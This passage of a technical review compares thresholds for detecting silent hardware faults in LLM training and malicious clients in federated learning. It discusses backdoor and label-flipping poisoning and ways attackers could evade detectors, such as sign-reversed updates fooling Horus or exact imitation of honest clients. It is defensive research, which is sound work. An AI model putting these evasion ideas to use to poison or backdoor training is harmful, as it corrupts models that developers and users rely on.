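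Comparing gradients between workers doesn't help much, because each worker has a different batch and the resulting differences are far larger than the error from a hardware fault. Ma and colleagues suggest adding one spare replica that repeats a different worker's batch at each step. This removes the difference caused by the data, so even a tiny error becomes visible. With 128 workers, this would add less than 1 percent to the computation and check each worker about once every 128 steps.

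It is less clear whether such small errors matter. During pre-training, the loss on the faulty machines looked almost identical to the loss on a healthy one, but the weights slowly drifted apart. Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer multiple-choice questions. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as the healthy one, and their answers differed from its answers no more than they would have if the data had been in a different order. But on one machine, the loss spiked near the end of training and the model got every question in one test set wrong.

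Some faults produce large gradients. Lei and colleagues report an incident on about 10,000 GPUs in which both the gradient norm and the loss spiked clearly. A high limit on the norm is therefore worth having because it adds almost no overhead, but it will probably catch only a minority of faulty machines.

### Detecting sudden changes in the model's updates

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, April 2026) uses the size of the changes to the weights instead. The researchers injected faults by flipping bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on a single GPU. The inputs were in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set the magnitude, and seven bits for the digits. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the final loss.

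Faults in the backward pass did the most damage. The gradient norm, normally about 2, rose to between 100 and 10¹⁹ in some runs and became infinite in others. Training systems usually clip gradients, shrinking any whose norm exceeds a limit. If the norm is infinite, the clipping formula divides by infinity and sets the whole gradient to zero. In data-parallel training, one faulty GPU could therefore waste every worker's batch.

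The detector looks at what happens after clipping. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, multiplies the learning rate by a running average of past gradients and divides by their typical size. For each group of parameters, the detector takes the root mean square of the resulting changes, and R is the largest of these values. The change statistic is the jump in R from one step to the next:

ΔR(t) = |R(t) − R(t−1)|

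In its simplest form, the rule flags a step if the jump ΔR is greater than μ/α, where μ is the average jump during a warm-up period and α is a sensitivity setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0.05, the limit is 20 times the average jump.

Large jumps can also occur in healthy training, so the full rule uses the gradient norm as a second signal. Let ΔG be the rise in the norm before clipping since the previous step, or 0 if it fell. The detector flags a step if

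ΔR > μ / (α · √ΔG)

With α = 0.05, the limit is 100μ if the norm rises by 0.04, 20μ if it rises by 1 and 2μ if it rises by 100. If the norm doesn't rise, no jump in R can trigger a flag. The detector also flags any step whose norm isn't a finite number.

This formula has a weakness in that its limit depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 100 multiplies every gradient by 100, but AdamW largely cancels the change, so R and μ stay about the same. The limit still drops to a tenth of its previous value. An α that works for one model may therefore be wrong for another with larger gradients.

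The fixed μ might miss faults later in a run. Changes to the weights shrink as the learning rate falls, so a late fault would produce a smaller jump, which might stay below a limit set at the start. The experiments wouldn't have shown this, because they covered only the first 10,000 steps of a 100,000-step schedule, when the learning rate was still near its peak.

After flagging a step, the system repeats it. If the results match, the jump was probably genuine. Otherwise, the system uses the new result.

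Altenbernd and colleagues tested values of α from 0.001 to 1. Larger values detected more faults but caused more unnecessary repeats. They chose 0.05, which produced no false alarms in the fault-free baseline runs. There were 21 such runs of 10,000 steps each. They then injected a fault about once every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps:

| Model size | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and detection |
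|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Detection added about 1 percent to training time and removed almost all the damage. But the experiment favours the detector, because these faults hit the two most sensitive operations and the most damaging of the bits that rarely crash training. The faults were also much larger than the errors that Ma and colleagues measured on real machines.

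The injected faults were also switched off during the repeat, but faults in production may remain active. All the incidents AEGIS detected came from lasting defects that recurred on the same GPU. If a defect appears once in thousands of attempts, the repeat will almost certainly be correct, but a GPU that fails every time may produce the same wrong answer twice. Repeating the step on another GPU avoids this problem.

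### How TrainSDC chose its multiplier

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, published in August, compare workers with each other and with their recent past. The threshold applies to the forward pass. In the Transformer networks behind language models, each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to a running vector. The detector measures how much this addition changes the vector's size:

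gain = log(size after) − log(size before)

Size here is the root mean square of the entries. All workers have the same weights at a given step, so their gains should be similar. The detector subtracts the median gain of the other workers from each worker's gain. The worker's score is how far this difference is from the median of recent differences, in units of their scaled MAD.

In the experiments there were six workers. The record covers the last 64 steps and leaves out the largest difference at each step, so it holds 320 values for each monitored block. The limit is

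2.5 × (the largest clean score so far)

where "so far" covers both 100 fault-free calibration steps and the current record. The multiplier therefore applies to the most extreme normal score rather than to the MAD. Depending on the layer and the block, the minimum limits range from about 10 to 25 scaled MADs. Dividing by 2.5 gives clean scores as high as 4 to 10 scaled MADs. If the scores were normal, the largest of several hundred would usually be little more than 3, so a conventional limit of three MADs would have produced frequent false alarms.

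To trigger the alarm, the highest score must also be at least 1.5 times the second highest. A parallel test applies the same kind of limit to the relative difference in gain. The 1.5 rule works well when one machine is faulty, but two attackers could defeat it by sending equally extreme values. A limit based on a maximum would be just as risky, because attackers could raise it as far as they liked with a single extreme value in the record.

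Xia and colleagues tried five multipliers on 200 further clean steps, using language models with the Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B designs. They also injected faults into either 10 or 100,000 elements of a block's output, with 48 tests of each kind per model. The recall columns give the result for 10 elements first:

| Multiplier | False alarms, Llama | False alarms, Qwen | Recall, Llama | Recall, Qwen |
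|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 33 of 200 | 17 of 200 | 100% / 100% | 15% / 67% |
| 1.5 | 3 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 35% / 85% | 15% / 67% |
| 2.0 | 1 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 35% / 85% | 15% / 67% |
| 2.5 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 35% / 85% | 15% / 67% |
| 3.0 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 35% / 85% | 15% / 67% |

They chose 2.5 because it was the smallest multiplier with no false alarms on either model. Recall was the same for multipliers from 1.5 to 3, so the faults evidently fell into two groups, one far above the limit and the other below it.

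The perfect recall for Llama at a multiplier of 1 is odd. Each test injected a fault into a saved training step. If the saved step already exceeded the lower limit without a fault, every test on that step would count as a detection. That would explain why recall fell abruptly at 1.5, but the published results don't show whether this happened.

### What a few hundred clean steps can establish

Seeing no false alarms in 200 steps at a multiplier of 2.5 is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 1.5 percent. At that rate, if steps are independent, the chance of seeing no alarms is (1 − 0.015)²⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. By the same criterion, the single alarm at a multiplier of 2 is compatible with rates up to about 2.4 percent. The difference between one alarm and none is therefore very weak evidence for preferring 2.5 to 2.

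Xia and colleagues got a better estimate from a longer test, running each model for 814 clean steps with the multiplier fixed at 2.5. Llama had one false alarm and Qwen had none, for a combined rate of one in 1,628 steps, or 0.061 percent. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.29 percent. A two-sided 95 percent interval has slightly higher upper limits, about 1.8 percent for the first test and 0.34 percent for the second. These limits are calculated from the published counts and would be higher if false alarms tend to cluster.

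Even the upper limit on the false alarm rate, 0.061 percent, is acceptable for a detector that only repeats steps. Suppose a job on 10,000 GPUs takes ten seconds per step and has one real incident every eight days. The detector would raise about 42 false alarms between incidents, and repeating those steps would take seven minutes. If the operator removed a GPU at every alarm, they would remove about 42 healthy GPUs for each incident. The false alarm rate would probably be higher with thousands of workers than with six, because the largest of many scores is more extreme.

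### Which faults TrainSDC catches

In complete training runs, recall depended strongly on how many elements the fault changed. Each run had 403 faults in the forward pass:

| Elements corrupted per fault | Recall, Llama | Recall, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

These figures include a second check that doesn't use the threshold. TrainSDC computes the queries and keys twice and compares fingerprints of the results. These vectors determine which tokens attend to each other. In earlier tests, faults in them barely changed the size of later values but caused the largest lasting increases in loss. A limit on size would therefore miss some of the most harmful faults, but the exact comparison caught all of them.

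Most of the remaining misses came from elsewhere in the layers. Faults in the attention scores and weights made up 29 percent of them, and corrupting more elements didn't make these faults easier to detect. The detector missed 45 faults in the attention weights at each of the three sizes.

TrainSDC multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same number afterwards. This makes faults in that pass less harmful but doesn't detect them. A small number in bfloat16 has zeros in its upper exponent bits, and flipping one of them to 1 can make the number enormous. In a larger number, more of these bits are already 1, so a flip is more likely to shrink it, and a gradient that is too small does much less harm than one that is far too large.

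In tests of each part alone, the threshold did little against small faults. With 10 corrupted elements, unprotected faults raised Llama's final loss by 0.017. The threshold alone reduced this increase to 0.014, while scaling the gradients alone reduced it to 0.0003. With 100,000 corrupted elements, training broke down both without protection and with scaling alone. The threshold alone kept training going but left the loss 0.09 above normal. All three parts together kept it within 0.001 of normal.

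Xia and colleagues also tested the detector of Altenbernd and colleagues. On Llama, it reduced the increase in final loss from 0.017 to 0.011 with 10 corrupted elements. With 100,000 corrupted elements, the increase was only 0.005 because the larger faults were easier to detect. The detector also slowed training by 12 percent, far more than in the original study, so the two implementations may differ.

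### A detector in a released product

MindSpore, Huawei's software for training models, includes a fault detector for the company's Ascend processors. The documentation page *Feature Value Detection* describes a two-stage method. The first stage samples parameter gradients on each device before the devices combine them, which would spread a fault to the others. The second stage runs a checksum on matrix multiplications to find the faulty device.

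In version 2.8.0, the absolute threshold is 1,000,000 and the relative threshold is 100. An example log lists a flagged value of 4.8 × 10³⁰ next to an average of 1.7 × 10²³ and a previous value of 1.8 × 10²⁸, so the relative test probably compares the value with one or both of these. By default, three anomalies within a window of 480 trigger the checksum. The unit is probably minutes, which would make the window eight hours, because in the example a checksum with its duration set to 1 finished about 66 seconds after the flag.

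These defaults are useful for catastrophic errors, but they would miss the faults on the 15 machines that Ma and colleagues studied if the gradients changed by only a few percent. This seems deliberate, since most such anomalies have no observable effect on the model, according to MindSpore. A high limit also avoids false alarms on models that the developers have never seen.

Because the second stage requires three anomalies, a device that fails once every few days would never trigger it. The default sampling interval is 10. If that means every tenth step, a fault that lasts one step has a one in ten chance of landing on a sampled step. Both stages are also off by default.

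MindSpore's stable documentation in August 2026 listed the same defaults, but an older version used two relative thresholds, 100,000 and 5,000, so anyone copying these numbers should check the version.

### Limits based on rounding error

The thresholds so far come from observed values. A checksum can instead use a limit calculated from the arithmetic. Suppose a processor multiplies matrices A and B to get C. Adding up each row of C should give the same result as first adding up each row of B and then multiplying A by those sums:

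(AB)1 = A(B1)

where 1 is a column of ones. The second calculation is much cheaper than repeating the whole multiplication. For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The first row of C is (19, 22), which adds up to 41. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 is also 41. If a fault changes the 22 to 26, the first sum becomes 45 and reveals the error.

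Because of rounding, the two sums usually differ slightly even on healthy hardware. The classic method calculates the largest difference that rounding could cause and flags anything above it. Setting this limit doesn't require data from clean training steps, and if the calculation is right, the difference on healthy hardware never exceeds it. The limit depends on the model and the stage of training only through the size of the numbers.

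In low-precision training, a limit based on the worst-case rounding error is too loose to be useful. Suppose a row of the matrix C has 4,096 values between 1 and 2. Rounding each value to bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.0039, so the row's sum could be off by as much as 16. A fault that changed one value by 10 would be within the limit. In practice, the rounding errors largely cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.14. A limit learned from fault-free training steps could therefore be below 1, which would catch that fault.

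With 32-bit numbers, the same calculation gives a maximum error of about 0.0002. Applying that limit to bfloat16 results would flag almost every healthy multiplication. Lei and colleagues identify this mismatch as a source of false alarms in earlier checksum methods. It may also partly explain why Ma and colleagues couldn't reliably detect errors when they tried checksums on their faulty machines. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that those faults were outside the matrix multiplication units.

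GPUs typically add up products in 32 bits and round to bfloat16 only at the end, so AEGIS computes the row sums before that rounding. In a test with injected errors as large as the typical 32-bit checksum difference, the 32-bit version detected 98 percent of them and the bfloat16 version detected none. The bfloat16 version matched that rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

Even with this improvement, AEGIS learns its tolerance from past checksum differences instead of using the theoretical limit. When a difference exceeds the tolerance, AEGIS schedules a replay of the suspect part of the calculation and raises the tolerance, for instance by doubling it, then lowers it again after a quiet period. This keeps a burst of harmless rounding errors from causing thousands of replays. Ten doublings would raise the tolerance about a thousandfold, which could hide a persistent fault,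 but each of those ten alarms would first have led to a replay.

The replay has to match the original exactly, so the tolerance only determines which calculations to repeat. AEGIS can therefore allow frequent false alarms at the first stage. In a test on eight machines with known faults, its methods together caught all eight, though no single method did. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests caught two.

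AEGIS also has an outlier rule for deviations that never reach the replay stage. At the end of each step, it compares each worker's checksum difference with the 90th percentile across the workers doing the same operation, and issues a warning if the difference is far larger, for example by a factor of a million. Even with such an extreme limit, Lei and colleagues traced only 11 of 21 warnings to GPUs with reproducible faults. Six more came from one GPU that looked highly suspicious but passed every offline test. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common.

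## Telling unusual honest participants from corrupted ones

Workers in a data centre normally draw their batches from the same dataset, so honest updates should resemble each other. In federated learning, each client trains on its own data, and honest updates can differ because the data do. One hospital may treat mostly children, and another may use a different scanner. A client's data usually change little between rounds, so an honest client that looks unusual once will probably look unusual every time. A detector that counts repeated flags will treat this as growing evidence of corruption.

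Pang and colleagues list four ways clients' data can differ. Clients can have different proportions of each label, different kinds of input for the same label, different labels for the same input, or different amounts of data. Local training makes their updates differ more, because a client usually takes many steps before sending its update, and each step fits its model more closely to its own data.

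### Seven clients and two

Suppose nine honest clients train a model with one parameter, currently 0. Seven have similar data and send updates of 0.94, 0.97, 0.99, 1.00, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.06. The other two have different data and send −0.5 and −0.6.

The median update is 0.99. The larger group's updates are at most 0.07 away from it, and the smaller group's are 1.49 and 1.59 away. The quartiles of the nine distances are 0.02 and 0.07, so Tukey's upper fence is 0.145. The rule flags only the two clients in the smaller group.

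If a third client joined the smaller group and sent −0.55, the upper quartile would rise to 1.13 and the fence to about 2.8, so all ten clients would pass. Three attackers sending the same values would pass too. A limit of three scaled MADs above the median distance would flag all three, whether they were honest or attackers. A rule that can withstand more attackers can therefore also exclude a larger honest minority.

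Suppose each update moves the parameter a tenth of the way to the value that best suits the client's data, which is about 10 for the larger group and −5.5 for the smaller one. Training would settle near 6.6 with all nine clients and near 10 without the smaller group. If a client's error is the squared distance from its best value, excluding the smaller group raises that group's error from about 146 to 240 and lowers the larger group's from about 12 to almost zero. The two groups' updates stay about 1.55 apart throughout, so the rule flags the same two clients in every round.

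Those two clients do the same work as everyone else, yet the model suits them and the people they serve less well than one produced by plain averaging would have. Plain averaging also favours the larger group, but it gives the smaller one some influence.

Overall accuracy can stay almost the same when the model gets much worse for a small group. If a group supplies 2 percent of the test examples and the model's accuracy on them drops from 80 to 40 percent, overall accuracy drops by only 0.8 percentage points.

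### Why the central limit theorem doesn't help

Han and colleagues use the central limit theorem to justify a limit measured in standard deviations, even when clients' data differ. According to the theorem, the average of many independent values from one distribution is approximately normal. A client's gradient is an average over its own examples, so the theorem could reasonably apply within each client. But gradients from different clients can still have different means.

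Averaging more examples per client makes a smaller group with a different mean gradient stand out more. Suppose gradients from single examples have a standard deviation of 10, with a mean of 1 in the larger group and −0.5 in the smaller group. For a single example, the difference of 1.5 is only 0.15 standard deviations. If each client averages 10,000 examples, the standard deviation of its average is 0.1, and the same difference is 15 standard deviations. Each average is close to normally distributed, but around its own client's mean.

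The proof by Han and colleagues assumes that each parameter has the same mean for every client. A client's difference from the average model is then only noise, and with enough parameters the length of that difference is nearly normally distributed. In the earlier example with a million entries, a shift of 0.1 in each raised the length from about 1,000 to 1,005. The length's standard deviation is only about 0.7, so an honest client whose data caused this shift would be about seven standard deviations above the mean. By this calculation, if clients have different means, the detector will almost certainly flag the unusual ones.

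In one of the paper's tests, four of ten clients sent random weights. The paper's measure of precision reached its maximum, which is possible only if the method removed every corrupted model and no honest ones. But random weights inflate the standard deviation, so unusual honest clients were less likely to be removed than they would be under a subtler attack.

### Learning a baseline in the first rounds

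Before any attack begins, *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) tries to learn how much honest clients differ. In each of the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds, the server computes the cosine similarity between every pair of clients' last-layer gradients. A clustering algorithm then splits the clients into two groups. The server treats the larger, denser group as honest, updates the model from that group alone, and records the mean and standard deviation of its similarities.

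After these "safe rounds", the server averages the recorded values to get a fixed mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then accepts a client only if

|similarity − μ| / σ ≤ z

where z is the chosen limit.

GShield assumes that the safe rounds contain no attackers, but it still excludes some clients because its algorithm always produces two groups. In the example with nine clients, it would put the seven in one group and the two in the other. The baseline would describe only the larger group, and the smaller one would probably fail the test for the rest of training. Sameera and colleagues intend to filter out "low-quality" updates as well as malicious ones, but an update can look low-quality simply because few other clients have similar data.

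Even without a distinct minority, the baseline may be too narrow. If honest similarities were normally distributed and the algorithm split them at the mean, the half it kept would have 60 percent of the original standard deviation. With z = 1.96, the server would later reject about 37 percent of honest clients. This is a rough illustration, because GShield clusters each client's whole list of similarities, not a single number.

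The experiments used two network traffic datasets and two image datasets. There were 50 clients, half of which took part in each round, and between 5 and 25 percent were malicious. To make the data uneven, Sameera and colleagues used a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random proportions. A smaller parameter makes the proportions more uneven, and GShield's tests used only 0.5. If a client's proportions of ten classes come from this distribution, two of its examples chosen at random belong to the same class 25 percent of the time on average with a parameter of 0.5, compared with 55 percent with a parameter of 0.1 and 10 percent with an even split.

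The attackers relabelled one class as another. On CIC-Darknet2020, one of the network datasets, with five safe rounds and 25 percent of clients malicious, the model trained with GShield recognised 76.8 percent of the attacked class. With each of the four other defences, it recognised at most 0.3 percent. On the FashionMNIST image dataset, with 15 safe rounds, GShield beat the best alternative by only 0.3 percentage points.

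Sameera and colleagues don't report how many honest clients GShield excluded. They report recall for the attacked class and an overall F1 score, neither of which measures how well the model works for clients with unusual data.

The assumption that the first rounds are free of attackers is also demanding, because in an open project an attacker could join at the start. Sameera and colleagues added attackers only after these safe rounds, which made up as much as 30 percent of training in the image tests. More safe rounds didn't always help. With 25 percent of clients malicious, going from 5 to 15 safe rounds raised recall from 83.7 to 91.2 percent on the other network dataset but lowered it from 76.8 to 62.3 percent on CIC-Darknet2020. The baseline may also become outdated as the model changes, and the researchers leave updating it to future work.

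### A score designed to ignore differences in data

Another approach is to measure something that varies little between honest clients. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* with low-rank adapters (LoRA). These leave a layer's weight matrix W unchanged and add the product of two much smaller matrices, BA. In their system, Horus, clients send only these small matrices, for the first and last layers of their models. Zhang and colleagues found that A was more stable than B across clients and rounds, so they use only A for detection.

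The score depends on A's singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs along each of its main directions. With the default settings, A has eight singular values. The server measures how evenly their total is spread over the eight (the entropy) and what share of it belongs to the largest five. It then combines each client's deviations from that round's averages on these two measures into one score. Because the score uses only these eight numbers, the server can compare clients whose models have different designs.

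Ignoring so much of the update also hides some attacks. Reversing the sign of a matrix doesn't change its singular values, and rescaling it doesn't change their relative sizes. A client could therefore train honestly, multiply A by −10, and get the same score. Horus later gives more weight to clients whose main direction matches the previous global direction, but it uses the absolute value of the match, so it wouldn't reduce the weight of a reversed matrix.

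The threshold is the 95th percentile of the current scores. With ten clients and distinct scores, the usual percentile calculation puts it between the two highest, so the server removes exactly one client per round. In the experiments, two of the ten clients were malicious from round 20 on, so the rule could remove at most one of them per round. In the first 19 rounds, it must have removed one honest client each time, a false alarm rate of 10 percent. These figures are inferred from the rule because Zhang and colleagues report accuracy but no false alarm rate.

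Horus had the highest accuracy in 49 of 54 combinations of dataset, attack and data split. The splits used Dirichlet parameters of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Its accuracy still fell as the data became more uneven. With flipped labels on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, it dropped from 57.4 percent at 0.5 to 44.7 percent at 0.1. Since the threshold could catch at most one of the two attackers in each round, much of the advantage over other methods probably came from the adapters and the weighting.

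In another test, accuracy dropped from 48.4 to 37.6 percent when the score used matrix B instead of matrix A. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to B's instability, which they say caused too many honest clients to be removed. But a percentile threshold removes one client per round whichever matrix the score uses, so B could have done worse only by causing the wrong client to be removed more often.

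Horus doesn't need attack-free rounds, but it does need most clients to be honest, because attackers also affect the averages it uses for comparison.

### AlignIns and the direction of updates

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, present AlignIns, a defence against backdoor attacks. In these attacks, malicious clients train the model to misclassify inputs that contain a hidden trigger, such as a small plus sign in an image, while it behaves normally on everything else. The server gives each update two scores:

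- The cosine similarity between the update and the current global model.
- The share of the update's largest entries, 30 percent by default, whose signs match the majority of clients.

The server standardises each score as (x − median) / σ, where σ is the ordinary standard deviation across clients. It removes a client if either of its standardised scores is above 1 or below −1, and then shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median length of those left. A few attackers can shift the standard deviation much more easily than the median.

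If honest scores are normally distributed, a limit of one standard deviation flags 32 percent of honest clients in each test. Together, the two tests flag 53 percent if their results are independent, or about 11 of 20 clients when there are no attackers. The paper's proof of robustness assumes that fewer than a third of clients are malicious and that the server keeps at least n − 2m updates, where n is the number of clients and m the number of attackers. With 20 clients and no attackers, the server would have to keep all 20 updates to meet the second assumption.

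Xu and colleagues don't give a false alarm rate, but they do report accuracy without an attack, which shows indirectly what the defences cost. They compared 20 clients with evenly divided data to 20 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5:

| Method | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven | CIFAR-100, even | CIFAR-100, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 89.47% | 85.05% | 64.29% | 63.33% |
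| AlignIns | 88.64% | 83.77% | 63.45% | 59.18% |
| m-Krum | 87.02% | 70.89% | 51.28% | 45.10% |

AlignIns lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point when data was spread evenly across clients, but by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 points on CIFAR-100 when it was spread unevenly. Excluding a client may reduce accuracy more on CIFAR-100 because each of its 100 classes has fewer examples, so a few clients can hold most of the examples of one class. AlignIns also shortens long updates, which may account for part of the loss. m-Krum lowered accuracy far more, by up to 18 points.

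They also tested different limits on the uneven data, with 20 percent of clients malicious. In the BadNet attack, malicious clients add the trigger to half of their training data. In the PGD attack, they also keep their models close to the global one. Each cell gives the share of triggered inputs on which the attack succeeded, then the share that the model still classified correctly:

| Limit for both scores | CIFAR-10, BadNet | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, BadNet | CIFAR-100, PGD |
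|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% / 76.4% | 3.3% / 79.4% | 0.6% / 43.2% | 0.6% / 46.2% |
| 1.0 | 1.7% / 81.3% | 2.3% / 81.2% | 0.5% / 44.7% | 0.5% / 48.4% |
| 2.0 | 57.5% / 37.5% | 81.3% / 17.7% | 0.8% / 47.1% | 0.7% / 47.0% |

On CIFAR-10, a limit of 2 let both attacks through, possibly because attackers inflate the standard deviation. If four of 20 clients have the same abnormal score, that score must be about 3.3 honest standard deviations from the median to exceed a limit of 2, but only about 1.1 to exceed a limit of 1. The stricter limit catches subtler attacks, but many honest clients are also that far from the median. On CIFAR-100, the looser limit stopped both attacks and gave the best result against BadNet. An operator who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether the looser limit will stop it.

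A stricter limit doesn't always give more protection. When Xu and colleagues lowered only the limit for similarity to the global model from 1 to 0.5, the success rate of the PGD attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.3 to 63.6 percent, perhaps because the server removed more honest clients and so gave any remaining attacker a larger share of the average. Chance differences between training runs could also have contributed.

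The thresholds also depended on the other part of the defence, in which the server shortens long updates. With even data, either score alone kept the BadNet attack's success rate below 4 percent. With uneven data, the rate was 94 percent with the sign score alone, 78 percent with the similarity score alone and 47 percent with both. It dropped to 1.7 percent only when the server also shortened long updates. Much of the protection on uneven data therefore came from limiting each client's influence, which doesn't require the server to decide who is honest.

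### Comparing clients with their own past

A client with unusual data may still be consistent over time. In the example with nine clients, a client that has sent about −0.5 in previous rounds wouldn't look suspicious if it sent −0.5 again, even though it differs from most of the others. Comparing each client with its own past could protect the smaller group, provided the group's data and the global model don't change too quickly.

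This comparison assumes the client was honest when the record began. An attacker that sends harmful updates from the first round looks consistent, and one that changes its behaviour gradually may never cross the limit. The server also needs to recognise returning clients. AlignIns assumes clients send their updates anonymously, which rules out individual records. If the server selects 20 of 100 clients at random each round, it sees each client only once every five rounds on average, so the latest record may be out of date.

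The first stage of the method by Han and colleagues includes a check of this kind, so a client's past can help trigger an investigation. But the second stage removes clients based only on their distance from the global model, so their past can't protect unusual but honest clients from removal.

Han and colleagues tested similarity limits from 0.5 to 0.9 and reported that the first stage succeeded at least 93 percent of the time with a limit of 0.5. Four of the ten clients in that test were malicious, so the result doesn't show how often the check would raise a false alarm without an attack. To counter attackers who know how the defence works, they proposed a version that compares clients only with a model estimated from the current round, without using their past models.

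### When honest and corrupted updates are identical

Better scores and thresholds can't always distinguish an unusual honest participant from a corrupted one. Suppose one hospital labels borderline scans as diseased, while most others label them as healthy. An attacker with the same scans could change the borderline labels from healthy to diseased. If both train correctly from the same global model with the same settings and batches, they send identical updates, so the server can't tell from the updates whose labels are genuine.

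Any detector that sees only the updates must give the same score to an honest hospital and an attacker who imitates it perfectly. If it flags 5 percent of honest clients with similarly unusual data, it also catches only 5 percent of the attackers who imitate them perfectly. A longer history doesn't help if the attacker imitates the same client in every round.

Xu and colleagues tested two attacks designed to evade AlignIns. In one, each malicious client copied the signs of an honest client's update. In the other, malicious clients matched the majority's sign in every entry. The backdoor worked on less than 2.4 percent of triggered inputs in both cases. Perfect agreement with the majority is unusual, so the two-sided limit caught the second attack. But both attacks imitated only one property of an honest update, so the tests don't cover attackers whose whole update could have come from an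 honest client with rare data.

The server needs information from outside the updates to tell unusual honest clients from corrupted ones. A trusted auditor could inspect a client's data, for example, or the server could measure how each update changes the loss on trial data. The trial data would have to represent the smaller group. In the example with nine clients, the smaller group's updates move the parameter away from 10, so they would look harmful on trial data drawn only from the larger group.

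Comparing clients only with others that have similar data would avoid flagging the smaller group merely for being different. But each group would then need its own honest majority. If a group has only two clients and they disagree, the comparison can't show which one is wrong. Several attackers could also form a group of their own.

A server without such information can still limit how much each client changes the model. If it shortens any update in the example that is longer than the median, 0.99, to that length, the smaller group's −0.5 and −0.6 stay as they are, while an attacker's −50 becomes −0.99. This doesn't stop an attacker that sends −0.99 in every round. The larger group's shortened updates average 0.98, but two such attackers in place of the smaller group would lower the overall average to 0.54.

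## Testing a threshold and finding what it misses

Developers can measure a detector's recall only on corruption they have planted, so the result depends heavily on what they plant. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and identified six flaws in how researchers test them. About 30 percent of the papers used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models resist attacks unusually well, and 40 percent used simplistic attacks. In most tests the attackers keep one strategy throughout training, according to *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), although a real attacker might switch after the first one fails.

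### The tests in order

A developer should begin with a long run in which every worker is honest, so that every flag is a false alarm, using settings chosen on other runs. The number of workers matters as well as the number of steps. In its clean run on the C4 dataset, SENTINEL banned none of the roughly 100 workers in the stages it checked. If false bans are independent, that result is compatible with a chance of up to 3 percent that an honest worker is banned in a run of that length. Pluralis, the company where Dolatabadi and colleagues developed SENTINEL, has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs in a public run. At that scale, a 3 percent chance would mean banning about 50 honest workers.

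The next step is to plant corruption in a range of sizes, from harmless to ruinous. Results at one size are a poor guide to results at others. TrainSDC's recall on Llama rose from 43 to 86 percent as the faults grew from 10 elements to 100,000. Each size also needs a matching run without the detector, to measure the harm the corruption does unchecked. The most important sizes are those at which corruption damages the model but the detector rarely flags it.

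The developer should then repeat the runs with several random seeds, varying the starting weights, the order of the data, which workers are corrupted and when the corruption starts. A detector that catches all 24 attackers in one run could still have a true recall of only 88 percent, and the uncertainty is larger if the attackers' chances of being caught depend on each other.

A test should count flagged updates separately from banned workers. In one run with subtle noise in the gradients, SENTINEL banned 79 percent of the attackers, after an average of 230 steps. Any update the verifiers didn't flag went into training. A ban normally takes only five flags, so the verifiers may have flagged only about 2 percent of those attackers' corrupted updates before banning them, or slightly more if forgiveness had erased some earlier flags.

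The last measurement is the model's final loss, with and without corruption and with and without the detector. These are SENTINEL's results for reversed activations on C4:

| | Without SENTINEL | With SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 3.821 | 3.819 |
| Reversed activations | 4.109 | 3.824 |

SENTINEL removed nearly all the damage from corrupted updates and did no measurable harm when there was no corruption. On the FineWeb dataset, the two uncorrupted runs ended at 3.840 without SENTINEL and 3.818 with it. SENTINEL banned no workers in the second run, so differences of about 0.02 between single runs are probably due to chance.

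### SENTINEL's main experiment

Dolatabadi and colleagues carried out much of this procedure. In their main experiment, they trained the 0.6-billion-parameter model on 128 workers for 5,000 steps. They began checking after a 1,000-step warm-up with only honest workers, because starting earlier caused many false alarms. Two of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious, and only a quarter of all attackers were active at once. The published percentages fit a total of 24 attackers, which would mean six were active at a time.

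This schedule limits the harm an undetected attacker can do. In one example, a worker starts its attack at step 4,411, with fewer than 600 steps left in the run. By then the learning rate has dropped to about 15 percent of its peak, so each corrupted update moves the model less than it would have earlier.

Placing exactly two attackers at each stage also makes the test easier than random recruitment would. SENTINEL requires that fewer than half of the workers at every stage be malicious. If each worker had an independent 25 percent chance of being malicious, a stage of eight would have at least four attackers 11 percent of the time. With 13 such stages, at least one would violate the requirement in 79 percent of runs.

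Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for the total number of attackers, b, that random assignment can tolerate:

b ≤ dp/2 − p · √((d/2) · ln(p/δ))

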